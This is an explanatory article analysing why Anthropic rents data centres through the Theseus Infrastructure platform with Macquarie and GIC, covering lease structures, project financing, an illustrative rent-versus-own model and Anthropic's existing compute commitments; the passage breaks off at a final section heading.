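# Why Anthropic rents its Theseus Infrastructure data centres instead of owning them

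## What did Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC agree in August 2026?

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform for developing and leasing data centres. Macquarie and GIC will own the platform and provide most of the equity for each site. Anthropic will be the main tenant under long-term leases. The partners will look for sites in the United States first.

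Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and the powered buildings that hold them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense and cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Depending so heavily on compute gives Anthropic an obvious reason to own the supply, but with Theseus it chose to rent. The partners have published few of the terms, so outsiders have to rely mostly on a three-paragraph press release on Macquarie's website (Macquarie, 2026) and on comparison with deals whose terms are public.

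### The three parties

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation based in San Francisco. It must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. When it announced Theseus, it was still a private company preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed the prospectus for that sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

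Macquarie Asset Management is the fund-management arm of Macquarie Group, an Australian financial company. It invests its clients' money through funds, and those funds, rather than Macquarie Group itself, will hold Macquarie's side of Theseus. For example, Macquarie said in its interim report for the 2026 financial year that it had agreed to sell Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, on behalf of two private infrastructure funds, alongside their co-investors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*, Macquarie had owned Aligned since 2018, when Aligned had two facilities, and closed the $40 billion sale on 20 July 2026, three weeks before the Theseus announcement. In its *2026 half-year result*, Macquarie also reported raising more than US$8 billion to invest in infrastructure in the Americas, including digital infrastructure. It has not said which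 of its funds will pay for Theseus.

GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves. The state set it up in 1981, and it now invests in shares, bonds, property and infrastructure in more than 40 countries. It also has experience with data centres. Chief Investment Officer's *Anthropic, GIC, Macquarie Team Up on Data Center Development* lists an investment in the operator Vantage Data Centers and a joint venture with Equinix and Canada's public pension investor.

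GIC is also a shareholder in Anthropic and has bought into at least three funding rounds. GIC (2026) called its stake in the $13 billion Series F round a "significant investment". In February 2026 it led the $30 billion Series G round with the investment firm Coatue, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Anthropic (2026) named GIC among the co-leaders of its $65 billion Series H round in May, at a valuation of $965 billion. Neither company gave the size of GIC's holding in those announcements. Macquarie was not among the investors Anthropic named in May.

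GIC will therefore own part of both the data centres and Anthropic, their tenant. A higher rent would help its investment in the data centres but hurt its investment in Anthropic. If Anthropic ran into serious trouble, both investments would probably lose value. Nobody has published how the partners handled GIC's dual role when they negotiated, or whether separate teams at GIC made the two investment decisions.

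### What there is to rent in a data centre

An AI data centre has several physical layers, and a different company can own each of them.

The land and the power connection are at the bottom. A developer needs a plot, permits, and either a link to the electricity grid or generators on the site. The industry measures a site's size by the electricity it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). Aligned's two facilities in 2018 drew a total of 85 megawatts. In May 2026, Anthropic said its recent agreements included one for five gigawatts of Google's chips.

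The land holds the building, the electrical equipment that carries power to the racks, and the cooling plant that removes heat. Cooling is needed because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

The data centres house the chips and the networks and storage that connect and feed them. Anthropic runs its models on AI chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Chips lose their usefulness much sooner than buildings do, and the lengths of Anthropic's contracts reflect this. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom for five years, while some of its power and building agreements run for twenty. A building on a twenty-year lease could hold several generations of chips.

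These layers give a frontier AI developer three main ways to rent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives an example of each from Anthropic's deals.

- A **building lease** is a contract to rent a powered data centre without the AI chips inside it. The tenant has to find the chips. TeraWulf, a data centre company, has reported a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky.
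- A **chip lease** is a contract to rent AI chips that another company owns. The tenant needs a building to put them in. One company, set up for the purpose, bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic.
- A **cloud contract** is a contract to buy computing as a service from a provider that runs both the building and the chips. Anthropic buys capacity in this way from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel on ninety days' notice.

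The three contracts commit a tenant for very different lengths of time. Anthropic could stop renting SpaceX's machines within a few months, whereas a tenant that signs a twenty-year building lease is betting that it will need that much power in the 2040s.

One data centre can involve more than one of these contracts, and more companies than a landlord and a tenant. Lockwood's notes on Anthropic's earlier arrangement with Fluidstack, a company that builds and runs AI computing sites, set out a likely division of work. A third party develops the land and puts up the building, Fluidstack installs and operates the chips, and Anthropic runs its models on them. Google promises to step in if Fluidstack cannot meet its lease obligations. Lockwood puts a question mark against Fluidstack's part, which suggests how hard it is for outsiders to understand these arrangements.

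Theseus looks like a building lease. The partners referred to "data center infrastructure" and facilities but never mentioned chips. A building lease would also fit the strategy in Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, of securing buildings early and putting off the larger spending on chips. This is still an inference, because "infrastructure" could include chips.

### The wording, term by term

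The partners describe Theseus as a platform to "develop, operate and lease" data centres to Anthropic. Developing normally covers finding land, obtaining permits and power, and managing construction. For a landlord, operating usually means handling the building's power, cooling, security and repairs. Under a building lease, the tenant or its contractor would run the chips, though the partners did not state this explicitly for Theseus.

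Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC "will work together to identify and develop new sites", so Anthropic has some role in both choosing the locations and developing them. How large that role is, and whether Anthropic can veto a site, is not public. The Next Web's statement that Anthropic "will not build" the data centres goes further than what the partners said.

Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant" at each site, meaning the main tenant, whose promise to pay rent lets the owner raise money to build. The term leaves room for smaller tenants, but the partners used "dedicated" in the title of their announcement and intend each facility to be "purpose-built" for Anthropic's needs. The Next Web took this to mean that Anthropic alone will use the sites. That reading is more likely, but only the leases could confirm it. The leases would also have to establish whether Anthropic may sublet space it does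 not need.

"Purpose-built" means that Anthropic's requirements will shape the design from the start, which is hard to arrange in an existing building. The term doesn't specify those requirements. A hall designed closely around one kind of chip might need costly changes for the next.

The partners did not say how long their "long-term agreements" would last. Twenty years is a reasonable guess, since it would match the Kentucky lease and the longest arrangements in Anthropic's prospectus. Their "initial focus on the United States" does not commit them to any particular state and allows them to build abroad later. They also repeated Anthropic's earlier promise to cover electricity price increases that consumers near the sites might otherwise face.

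### "The majority of the equity"

The Macquarie funds and GIC will own the platform and "fund the majority of the equity for each ...", the phrase that reporters most often oversimplified. Equity is the owners' money in a project. Lenders are repaid before the owners, so the owners bear the first losses.

The Macquarie funds and GIC could meet their commitment with very different amounts of equity. Suppose, using invented figures, that a data centre costs $10 billion to build, with lenders providing $7 billion and owners providing $3 billion. The funds and GIC could meet their commitment by putting in either $1.6 billion or $2.9 billion. Other investors would have to provide the remaining $1.4 billion of equity in the first case, but only $100 million in the second.

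The partners did not name this other party. It could be another infrastructure fund, a local developer, a supplier with an interest in the site, or Anthropic. The investors could own all of the platform and still share ownership of individual projects if Theseus put each data centre into a separate company and sold a minority stake in it. Developers often do this, but no public document shows that Theseus will.

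The announcement is consistent with Anthropic putting in no equity, and also with it taking a minority share in every site. The Next Web nonetheless wrote that Anthropic "will not fund" the data centres, and Chief Investment Officer wrote that the Macquarie funds and GIC will own and fund the partnership, without mentioning any remaining equity. Both statements go further than the evidence. The Next Web gave the correct wording a few lines later, as did the Bloomberg report that ran as Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026), in which the two investors fund "a bulk of the equity".

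The amount of debt is just as uncertain. The partners said the developments "will require significant capital investment" but did not mention borrowing. Developers usually borrow much of the cost of large infrastructure projects, so some debt is likely.

### What the partners did not disclose

Bloomberg reported that the companies shared no details of planned spending or the size of the projects.

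| Not disclosed | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Total investment, and how much of it is debt | How much capital Anthropic avoids raising |
| Who supplies the rest of the equity | Whether Anthropic shares in the owners' gains and losses |
| Capacity in megawatts | How many chips the sites can hold |
| Locations | The price of power, and the wait for a grid connection |
| Construction and opening dates | When Anthropic gets the space and starts to pay |
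| Rent, and the length of the leases | The size of Anthropic's total obligation |
| Options to renew, leave early or buy | What Anthropic can do if its needs change |
| Guarantees | Who pays the owners if Anthropic cannot |
| Who buys the chips | Whether Anthropic must arrange a second, possibly larger, financing |

The partners may not have settled all of these points by August. They wrote that they would identify sites together, and they did not claim to have signed a lease for any particular building. The investors' lawyers used similar language on the same day. Simpson Thacher's *Macquarie Asset Management and GIC to Form Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) says the firm "is representing" the two investors in a partnership to establish the platform. The lawyers it lists work on mergers, tax, executive pay, antitrust and intellectual property, the specialties an investor needs to set up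 a company and hire its managers. It lists no one under real estate or project lending, the work that comes with a particular site. The list may be incomplete and other firms may handle that work, so this is only a hint that Theseus was at an early stage.

As of early December 2026, the partners do not appear to have announced a site, a construction loan or a chief executive for Theseus. Four months is a short time to secure land and power for a large data centre, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of trouble.

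Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October describes a programme called Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases what it needs from them. Theseus would fit that description, but the programme's figures are a poor guide to Theseus. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Five years is the length of Anthropic's chip leases and far shorter than its longest building agreements. Global Data Center Hub notes that the first Anthropic Direct facility opened during 2026. That facility almost certainly wasn't part of Theseus, which was still looking for sites in August.

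Global Data Center Hub also reports that Anthropic took on about $245 billion of further minimum obligations after 30 June through new or amended agreements. Those agreements could include a Theseus lease, but the total is not broken down by landlord, so it cannot be used to estimate what Anthropic will pay Macquarie's funds and GIC.

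## How does a tenant's promise to pay rent get a data centre built?

A data centre developer spends billions of dollars before it receives any rent. If a reliable tenant has already signed a long lease, lenders will advance most of that money, because they expect the rent to repay them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites financed this way that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Companies set up for those projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment.

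The nearest comparison for Theseus is TeraWulf's Kentucky campus, at Hawesville, because Anthropic will rent it directly and pay for its own computing equipment.

### What a gigawatt costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. The buildings and their power supply cost about $13 billion, and chips and other computing equipment cost the remaining $28 billion.

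Other estimates are similar. The Chinese site 金融界, in *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), uses Epoch AI's cost model to reach a total of nearly $38 billion. Converting the model's yearly costs back to upfront costs with Epoch AI's own factors gives about $11 billion for the building and $26 billion for servers and networks. The research firm Bernstein estimates $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026). Foxconn, which makes AI servers, expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) gives the lowest range, $21 billion to $31 billion, including $8 billion to $14 billion for the building.

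Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh counts all the power a site draws, including power for cooling, while Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment. By Epoch AI's measure, Van Nieuwerburgh's building would cost nearly $16 billion per gigawatt.

Hawesville will supply 401 megawatts to computing equipment. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, TeraWulf will spend an estimated $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and permanent site works, and Anthropic will spend about $10 billion on the computing equipment. That is $9 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt for the buildings and site works, and $25 billion per gigawatt for the equipment. By December TeraWulf was planning to raise about $6 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. The larger sum may include interest during construction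 and cash reserves, or the project may have become more expensive.

A building lease therefore covers the smaller part of the bill.

### Land, power and a signature

The developer first needs a site with electricity, and at this stage it is mostly risking its own money. Cleary Gottlieb reports that power projects completed in 2022 took five years to get from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, up from less than three years in 2008. Local opposition can also stop a project. In July 2026, for example, New York paused environmental permits for the largest data centres for up to a year.

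TeraWulf avoided some of the wait at Hawesville by taking over a former aluminium smelter, which already had heavy transmission lines. The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Adds $500M Bridge Loan for Kentucky AI Data Center* (2026) reports that TeraWulf arranged a 364-day loan of up to $500 million for the site in March. Anthropic did not sign its lease until July, so TeraWulf and its lenders risked being left with a partly developed site and no tenant.

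Theseus starts with an identified tenant, so its owners are less exposed to that danger. They could still spend money on a site that never gets power or permits. Nobody has disclosed whether Anthropic would share the cost of an abandoned site.

The lease then sets the rent, the length of the term and the date by which the landlord must deliver the building. It also sets out when the tenant may leave early and how much the tenant must pay to do so. Many data centre leases are "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays property tax, building insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. This makes the landlord's income easier to predict. The tenant has promised a great deal of money but usually pays no rent until it receives the building.

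### Equity, debt and construction

Once the lease is signed, the owner can raise the rest of the money. It normally puts the site, the lease and the construction contracts into a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. Investors supply the equity, and lenders supply project debt, a loan they expect the project's income to repay. If the project fails, the lenders can take the building, but they usually cannot pursue the parent company for the shortfall.

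Hut 8, a data centre developer, borrowed nearly all the cost of River Bend, a 245-megawatt project in Louisiana, against a tenant's lease. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026) describes how its subsidiary sold $3.25 billion of bonds in April 2026, backed by a 15-year, $7 billion lease to Fluidstack. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8, puts the debt at 95% of the project's cost, a record for this kind of data centre bond. That percentage implies a total cost of about $3.4 billion. Chowdhry (2026), in *Hut 8*, reports that the developer recovered about $184 million it had already invested from the proceeds.

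Construction is the riskiest period for the owners and lenders, because they have spent heavily and interest is accumulating while the building earns nothing. Developers try to pass some of this risk to a contractor. At River Bend, according to King & Spalding, the engineering company Jacobs took responsibility for everything from design to final testing. A serious delay can still make the financing fail, because it may entitle the tenant to cancel the lease. Cleary Gottlieb warns that a guarantee of the rent might then never take effect. The tenant has less cash at stake, but it may have ordered chips that it has nowhere to install.

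### Rent, refinancing and the end of the lease

Large campuses usually open one building at a time. TeraWulf, for example, aims to deliver its first capacity at Hawesville in the second half of 2027 and to finish in 2028. As each building opens, the tenant installs its chips and begins to pay rent. The project company uses the rent first to cover any costs the tenant does not bear, then to pay the lenders, and distributes the rest to the owners. Once rent begins, the main danger for the owners and lenders is that the tenant will stop paying.

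Some owners have to replace the original loan long before the lease ends. TeraWulf's lawyers at Paul, Weiss note that the company's $3.2 billion of bonds for Lake Mariner, another site serving Anthropic, fall due in 2030. The leases there have initial terms of ten years. TeraWulf will probably have to borrow again, on terms that depend on interest rates and lenders' confidence in AI at the time. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's has drawn attention to data centre loans maturing between 2027 and 2029.

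River Bend avoids this problem. Hut 8 will repay the whole debt in instalments over 16.5 years, roughly the construction period plus the lease (Hut 8, 2026). More owners are now using long bonds like these, and PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that the "maturity wall", the many loans due at about the same time, has become less of a worry.

When the lease ends, the tenant can renew it or leave, and the owner can find another tenant, refit the building or sell it. The building's value at that point is called its residual value. The power connection should still be useful, but the cooling and electrical systems may not suit the latest chips. The owner normally bears the risk that the residual value will be low, though a lease can shift that risk to the tenant. Meta, which sold an 80% stake in its Hyperion data centre to the investment firm Blue Owl, can leave the site every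 four years. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that if Meta leaves and the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

### A $10 billion example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not Theseus's terms. A data centre building costs $10 billion. Its owners put in $3 billion of equity and borrow the other $7 billion at 6.5%. They let the building for 15 years at an annual rent of 8% of its cost, or $800 million.

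Interest takes $455 million in the first year and leaves $345 million, or 11.5% of the owners' equity, before operating costs, tax and repayment of the loan. Clearing the debt in 15 equal annual payments, interest included, would take about $744 million a year. That would leave the owners $56 million, less than 2% of their equity.

Their profit would then depend on the building's value after 15 years. If it were still worth $10 billion, they would have earned about 9.5% a year, ignoring tax and the construction period. If it were worth $5 billion, they would have earned about 5% a year. If it were worthless, they would have recovered only $0.8 billion of their $3 billion.

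Owners in recent deals get much higher rents. River Bend's lease averages $467 million a year, nearly 14% of the project's cost. Rallies' *Hut 8 Secures $3.25 B 6.192% Bond* reports that the rent rises by 3% a year, which would put the first year's rent at about 11% of cost. The 20-year Hawesville leases are worth $19 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. That averages $950 million a year, or about 16% of the $6 billion TeraWulf plans to raise. At 12% of cost, the owners in the example would earn almost 13% a year even if the building became worthless. Macquarie's funds and GIC may accept less than TeraWulf or Hut 8, but 8% is probably a low guess for Theseus.

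The tenant in the example pays $12 billion over the 15 years. Later payments are less of a burden than earlier ones, because the tenant can use the money in the meantime. If the tenant must offer its funders a return of 7% a year, known as its cost of capital, the payments are worth about $7.3 billion today.

The tenant could instead build the data centre itself. It would spend $10 billion early, pay no rent, and still own the building in year 15. If the building were still worth $10 billion then, that would be worth $3.6 billion today at a 7% discount rate. The net cost of owning would be $6.4 billion, which is less than the cost of renting. If the building lost half its value, owning would cost $8.2 billion and renting would be cheaper.

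| Tenant's cost of capital | Cost of renting | Cost of owning, if the building is later worth $10bn | Cost of owning, if it is later worth $5bn | Value in year 15 at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.3bn | $5.2bn | $7.6bn | $3.5bn |
| 7% | $7.3bn | $6.4bn | $8.2bn | $7.5bn |
| 10% | $6.1bn | $7.6bn | $8.8bn | $16.4bn |

*Illustrative figures in today's money, counted from handover. They leave out tax, and upkeep, which the tenant would pay either way under a triple-net lease.*

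A company that can raise money at 5% should build for itself unless it expects the building to lose about two-thirds of its value, while one that raises money at 10% should rent unless it expects the building to gain more than 60%. The comparison slightly understates the cost of owning because it leaves out financing during construction. If the company spent the $10 billion an average of one year before handover, financing at 7% would add $0.7 billion.

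The level of rent matters at least as much. At 12% of cost, the rent would have a present value of $10.9 billion for a tenant with a 7% cost of capital. That tenant would do better to build the data centre itself, even if it had to abandon the building after 15 years. A tenant that agrees to such a rent must find capital expensive or hard to raise, or need the building sooner than it could build one. How the tenant accounts for the lease doesn't change these figures.

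### Why lenders care who the tenant is

Lenders to a leased data centre base the size of the loan on how much the rent can repay. At 6.5% interest, the example's $800 million a year could pay off about $7.5 billion over 15 years, with nothing to spare. If lenders doubted the tenant and charged 8.5%, the same rent could pay off only $6.6 billion. They might also want the rent to exceed the loan payments by a quarter, in case the tenant paid late. The loan would then shrink to $5.3 billion, and the owners would have to find $4.7 billion of equity instead of $3 billion and would probably ask for more rent in return.

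This is a problem for a young company like Anthropic. Its revenue has grown very fast, but lenders have little evidence of how it would cope with a bad year. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had no public credit ratings and could not support large infrastructure financings on their own. The usual remedy is credit support, a promise by a financially stronger company to pay if the tenant does not.

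Anthropic's lease of Google's chips gives some idea of what such a promise is worth. Epoch AI reports that the company that bought the chips pays 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. The gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders it supports are also first in line for repayment. The unsupported loans also show that Van Nieuwerburgh's judgement was a little too strong, since some investors would take a risk on Anthropic without a guarantor if they were paid a higher interest rate.

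Recent financings of buildings show how debt shares and interest rates vary.

| Project | Debt | Share of cost | Interest rate | Credit rating | Who stands behind the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (October 2025) | $3.2bn | Not known | 7.75% | BB | Fluidstack, with support from Google |
| Hyperion (October 2025) | $27bn | About 90% | 6.58% | A+ | Meta |
| River Bend (April 2026) | $3.25bn | 95% | 6.192% | BBB− | Fluidstack, with support from Google |
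| Beacon Point (June 2026) | $4.25bn | Not known | 6.129% | BBB (Moody's Baa2) | Unnamed tenant rated AA− or higher |
| Hawesville (planned, December 2026) | About $5bn | About 83% | Not yet set | Below investment grade | Anthropic, with support from Google |

Ratings of BBB− and above are "investment grade", which many cautious investors require. Van Nieuwerburgh says debt usually funds 70% to 80% of data centre buildings and their power supply. The three known shares are therefore all high, and the example's 70% is at the bottom of the range.

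River Bend and Beacon Point make the best comparison, because Hut 8 is developing both and borrowed for them less than two months apart. Converge Digest reports that the Beacon Point tenant has a rating of AA− or higher, but its lenders accepted a margin over US government bonds only 0.2 percentage points lower than at River Bend, according to Hut 8. With Google's promise behind it, Fluidstack could support a loan almost as cheap as one backed by a tenant with excellent credit.

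Google also supported Lake Mariner, where TeraWulf pays 7.75% interest. Even with Google's support, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, because that support begins for each lease only when the lease does. They also depend on TeraWulf being able to refinance in 2030. Weak demand cannot explain the rate, since Bloomberg's *'Google Backstop' Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of bonds.

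Outside finance can be expensive even for a strong tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the Hyperion debt costs at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. This adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the bonds, which Meta pays through its rent.

Google will back the rent at Hawesville only until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026). The partners in Theseus have not mentioned a guarantor. Macquarie's funds and GIC could manage without one by putting in more equity and borrowing less, or by waiting for Anthropic's credit to improve.

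### Why Macquarie's funds and GIC want to be landlords

Infrastructure funds and sovereign investors often want to invest large sums for decades in return for a steady income. A 15- or 20-year lease offers that, especially if the rent rises every year and the tenant pays for upkeep. If the tenant also supplies the chips, the landlord avoids owning the equipment that loses value fastest. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, doesn't need quick returns and describes its approach as long-term.

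Macquarie's record shows a second motive, which is to profit from building up a data centre business and selling it. The Next Web reports that Macquarie's funds expanded Aligned before its $40 billion sale to the AI Infrastructure Partnership, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners. The owners' profit was less than $40 billion because they had to pay for the expansion. Macquarie has also invested in the data centre companies AirTrunk and Applied Digital, according to Chief Investment Officer.

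GIC has also backed companies that intend to grow. It and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority invested $1.6 billion in Vantage Data Centers' Asia-Pacific business. GIC says the money will help Vantage buy a large campus in Johor, Malaysia, and expand further in the region.

Theseus's owners could earn a return from Anthropic's rent and, later, from selling single sites or the whole platform. Aligned is only a partial guide to what they might earn, because Macquarie's funds sold it during a boom in demand for data centres and may not be so fortunate again. A buyer of Theseus would also rely largely on one tenant.

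Data centres also protect investors from stock market falls less than they used to. Van Nieuwerburgh found that a 1% move in the market used to go with a move of about 0.5% in the shares of American data centre property companies, but in recent years has gone with a move of about 1%. Theseus has no listed shares, so its owners will not see its value change from day to day, but they would probably get a lower price if they had to sell during a slump.

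## What does Theseus add to the computing Anthropic already rents?

Anthropic already rents most of its compute through cloud contracts, chip leases and building leases. Its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, reached $900.9 billion in the prospectus amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Theseus would add buildings but, as far as the partners have disclosed, no chips. Its first building is unlikely to open before 2028.

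### Cloud contracts

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Sean's calculation from the amended prospectus of 2 November (*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). It could spend up to $120.5 billion more with SpaceX.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
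| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe roughly another $21 billion, subject to some adjustments. The Google minimum is still rising. It was about $114.5 billion in the first public version of the prospectus, a week before the amendment, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

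Anthropic's right to cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered could be useful. Sean notes that in October Microsoft told investors some of the computing it rents from other companies was arriving late. Whether any of that was for Anthropic is not public.

The table leaves out a further purchase of Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers $125 billion to $150 billion for that computing. Zinner explains that the price depends on how much capacity arrives and how the providers deploy it, and that Anthropic keeps the estimate out of its table of commitments.

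The SpaceX arrangement has grown the fastest. The first agreement, at $1.25 billion a month, gave Anthropic more than 220,000 chips drawing over 300 megawatts, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then signed further deals, the latest in October. It expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, when the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month. That is close to the $3.3 billion a month Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. It is also equivalent to about $37 billion a year, more than the combined minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which average about $34 billion a year.

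Anthropic may never pay SpaceX the full $120.5 billion. Neither company can cancel during the agreements' initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would be out of both agreements by about the end of June, having paid at most about $22 billion for the months from December.

Of Anthropic's computing contracts, the one with SpaceX is the easiest to leave but also the least reliable, because SpaceX can leave on the same terms and has an AI business that competes with Anthropic. Three months is far too short to build a replacement data centre, so if SpaceX left, Anthropic would have to find the computing elsewhere or do without it.

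Anthropic also buys from smaller companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found a seven-year commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai that only Akamai had disclosed by name. It also found that Anthropic's commitment to Nscale, a young computing company, is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue in an average year. CoreWeave, another AI computing specialist, has also announced a deal with Anthropic, but the contract does not appear by name in either company's filings.

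### Buildings from Fluidstack and other developers

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres with Fluidstack. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the first sites, in Texas and New York, would open during 2026 and be tailored to Anthropic's work.

Anthropic called the plan an investment, but it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Developers and their lenders must therefore be paying for most of the buildings, as they do at the five sites that Epoch AI studied. Unlike the cloud minimums, the $50 billion is a planned amount and not a sum that Anthropic owes under a contract.

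At many of these sites, Fluidstack, not Anthropic, is the developer's tenant. Fluidstack sells the computing to Anthropic, as 张 describes in *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*. For Anthropic, this resembles a cloud contract, except that the data centre serves a single customer.

In 2026 Anthropic began seeking leases in its own name. By June it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for American data centres and was discussing support from Google, according to a report in The Information summarised in Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Such agreements often don't lead to leases, but Anthropic signed the Hawesville lease with TeraWulf within weeks.

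For another Anthropic lease, a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley reportedly agreed to make a much larger loan, of $15 billion, to Nexus Data Centers, a private developer in Texas. Google would guarantee Anthropic's rent. MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) reported the deal ten days before the Theseus announcement. Theseus was therefore one of several ways Anthropic was looking for data centres that summer.

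### The $35 billion chip lease

In June 2026, the American investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the debt behind Anthropic's lease of Google's chips. 李 describes the deal's structure in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, drawing on the Financial Times.

1. Lenders and an owner put money into a special-purpose vehicle. Atlas SP Partners, a part of Apollo, supplied $800 million of equity and became the owner.
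2. The vehicle buys chips that Google designed, enough for more than a gigawatt of computing.
3. It leases the chips to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the lenders.
5. If Anthropic stops paying for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips and uses the money to repay the senior lenders, who are first in line.
6. If the sale does not raise enough to repay the senior lenders, Broadcom makes up the difference.

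Institutional investors, including Apollo's insurance company Athene, bought $24 billion of the senior debt. Banks took most of the rest, at one percentage point above the interest rate on US government bonds. Broadcom does not support the $4.5 billion of junior debt.

The owner's equity is about 2% of the money, compared with 5% to 17% in the building projects whose debt shares are known. Chips lose value quickly, so lenders would normally want the owner to put in more equity, but here Broadcom's promise largely replaces it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $20 billion of senior debt, and that the chips then sold for $12 billion. Broadcom would pay the senior lenders the remaining $8 billion, and the junior lenders and Atlas would get nothing from the sale.

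The evidence clearly indicates that Broadcom guarantees the debt, though some accounts of the deal name Google. Cape Fear Advisors reports from company filings that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, close to the roughly $30 billion of senior debt in press accounts. 张 also reports that Google's guarantees cover the buildings, while separate financing pays for the chips inside them, often with a guarantee from Broadcom. The confusion is understandable because Google designs the chips and guarantees the rent on many of the buildings that will hold them.

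The chips will probably go into the buildings at Fluidstack's sites. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the chips will go to data centres in states including New York, Texas and Louisiana. Fluidstack rents Lake Mariner in New York and River Bend in Louisiana. The overlap in states is suggestive, but it does not show which chips will go into which building.

Broadcom also lets Anthropic defer rent. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Instead of paying in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports the terms from the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest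 to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent deferred for three years at 9% would grow to about $1.3 billion.

That rate is slightly higher than the 8.5% that junior lenders to the special-purpose vehicle receive. Broadcom and those lenders are both relying largely on Anthropic's ability to pay, and they have priced the risk similarly. The equipment behind the $42 billion of notes may overlap with the chips behind the $35 billion of debt, so adding the two figures could count some equipment twice.

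### Why Google guarantees its customer's rent

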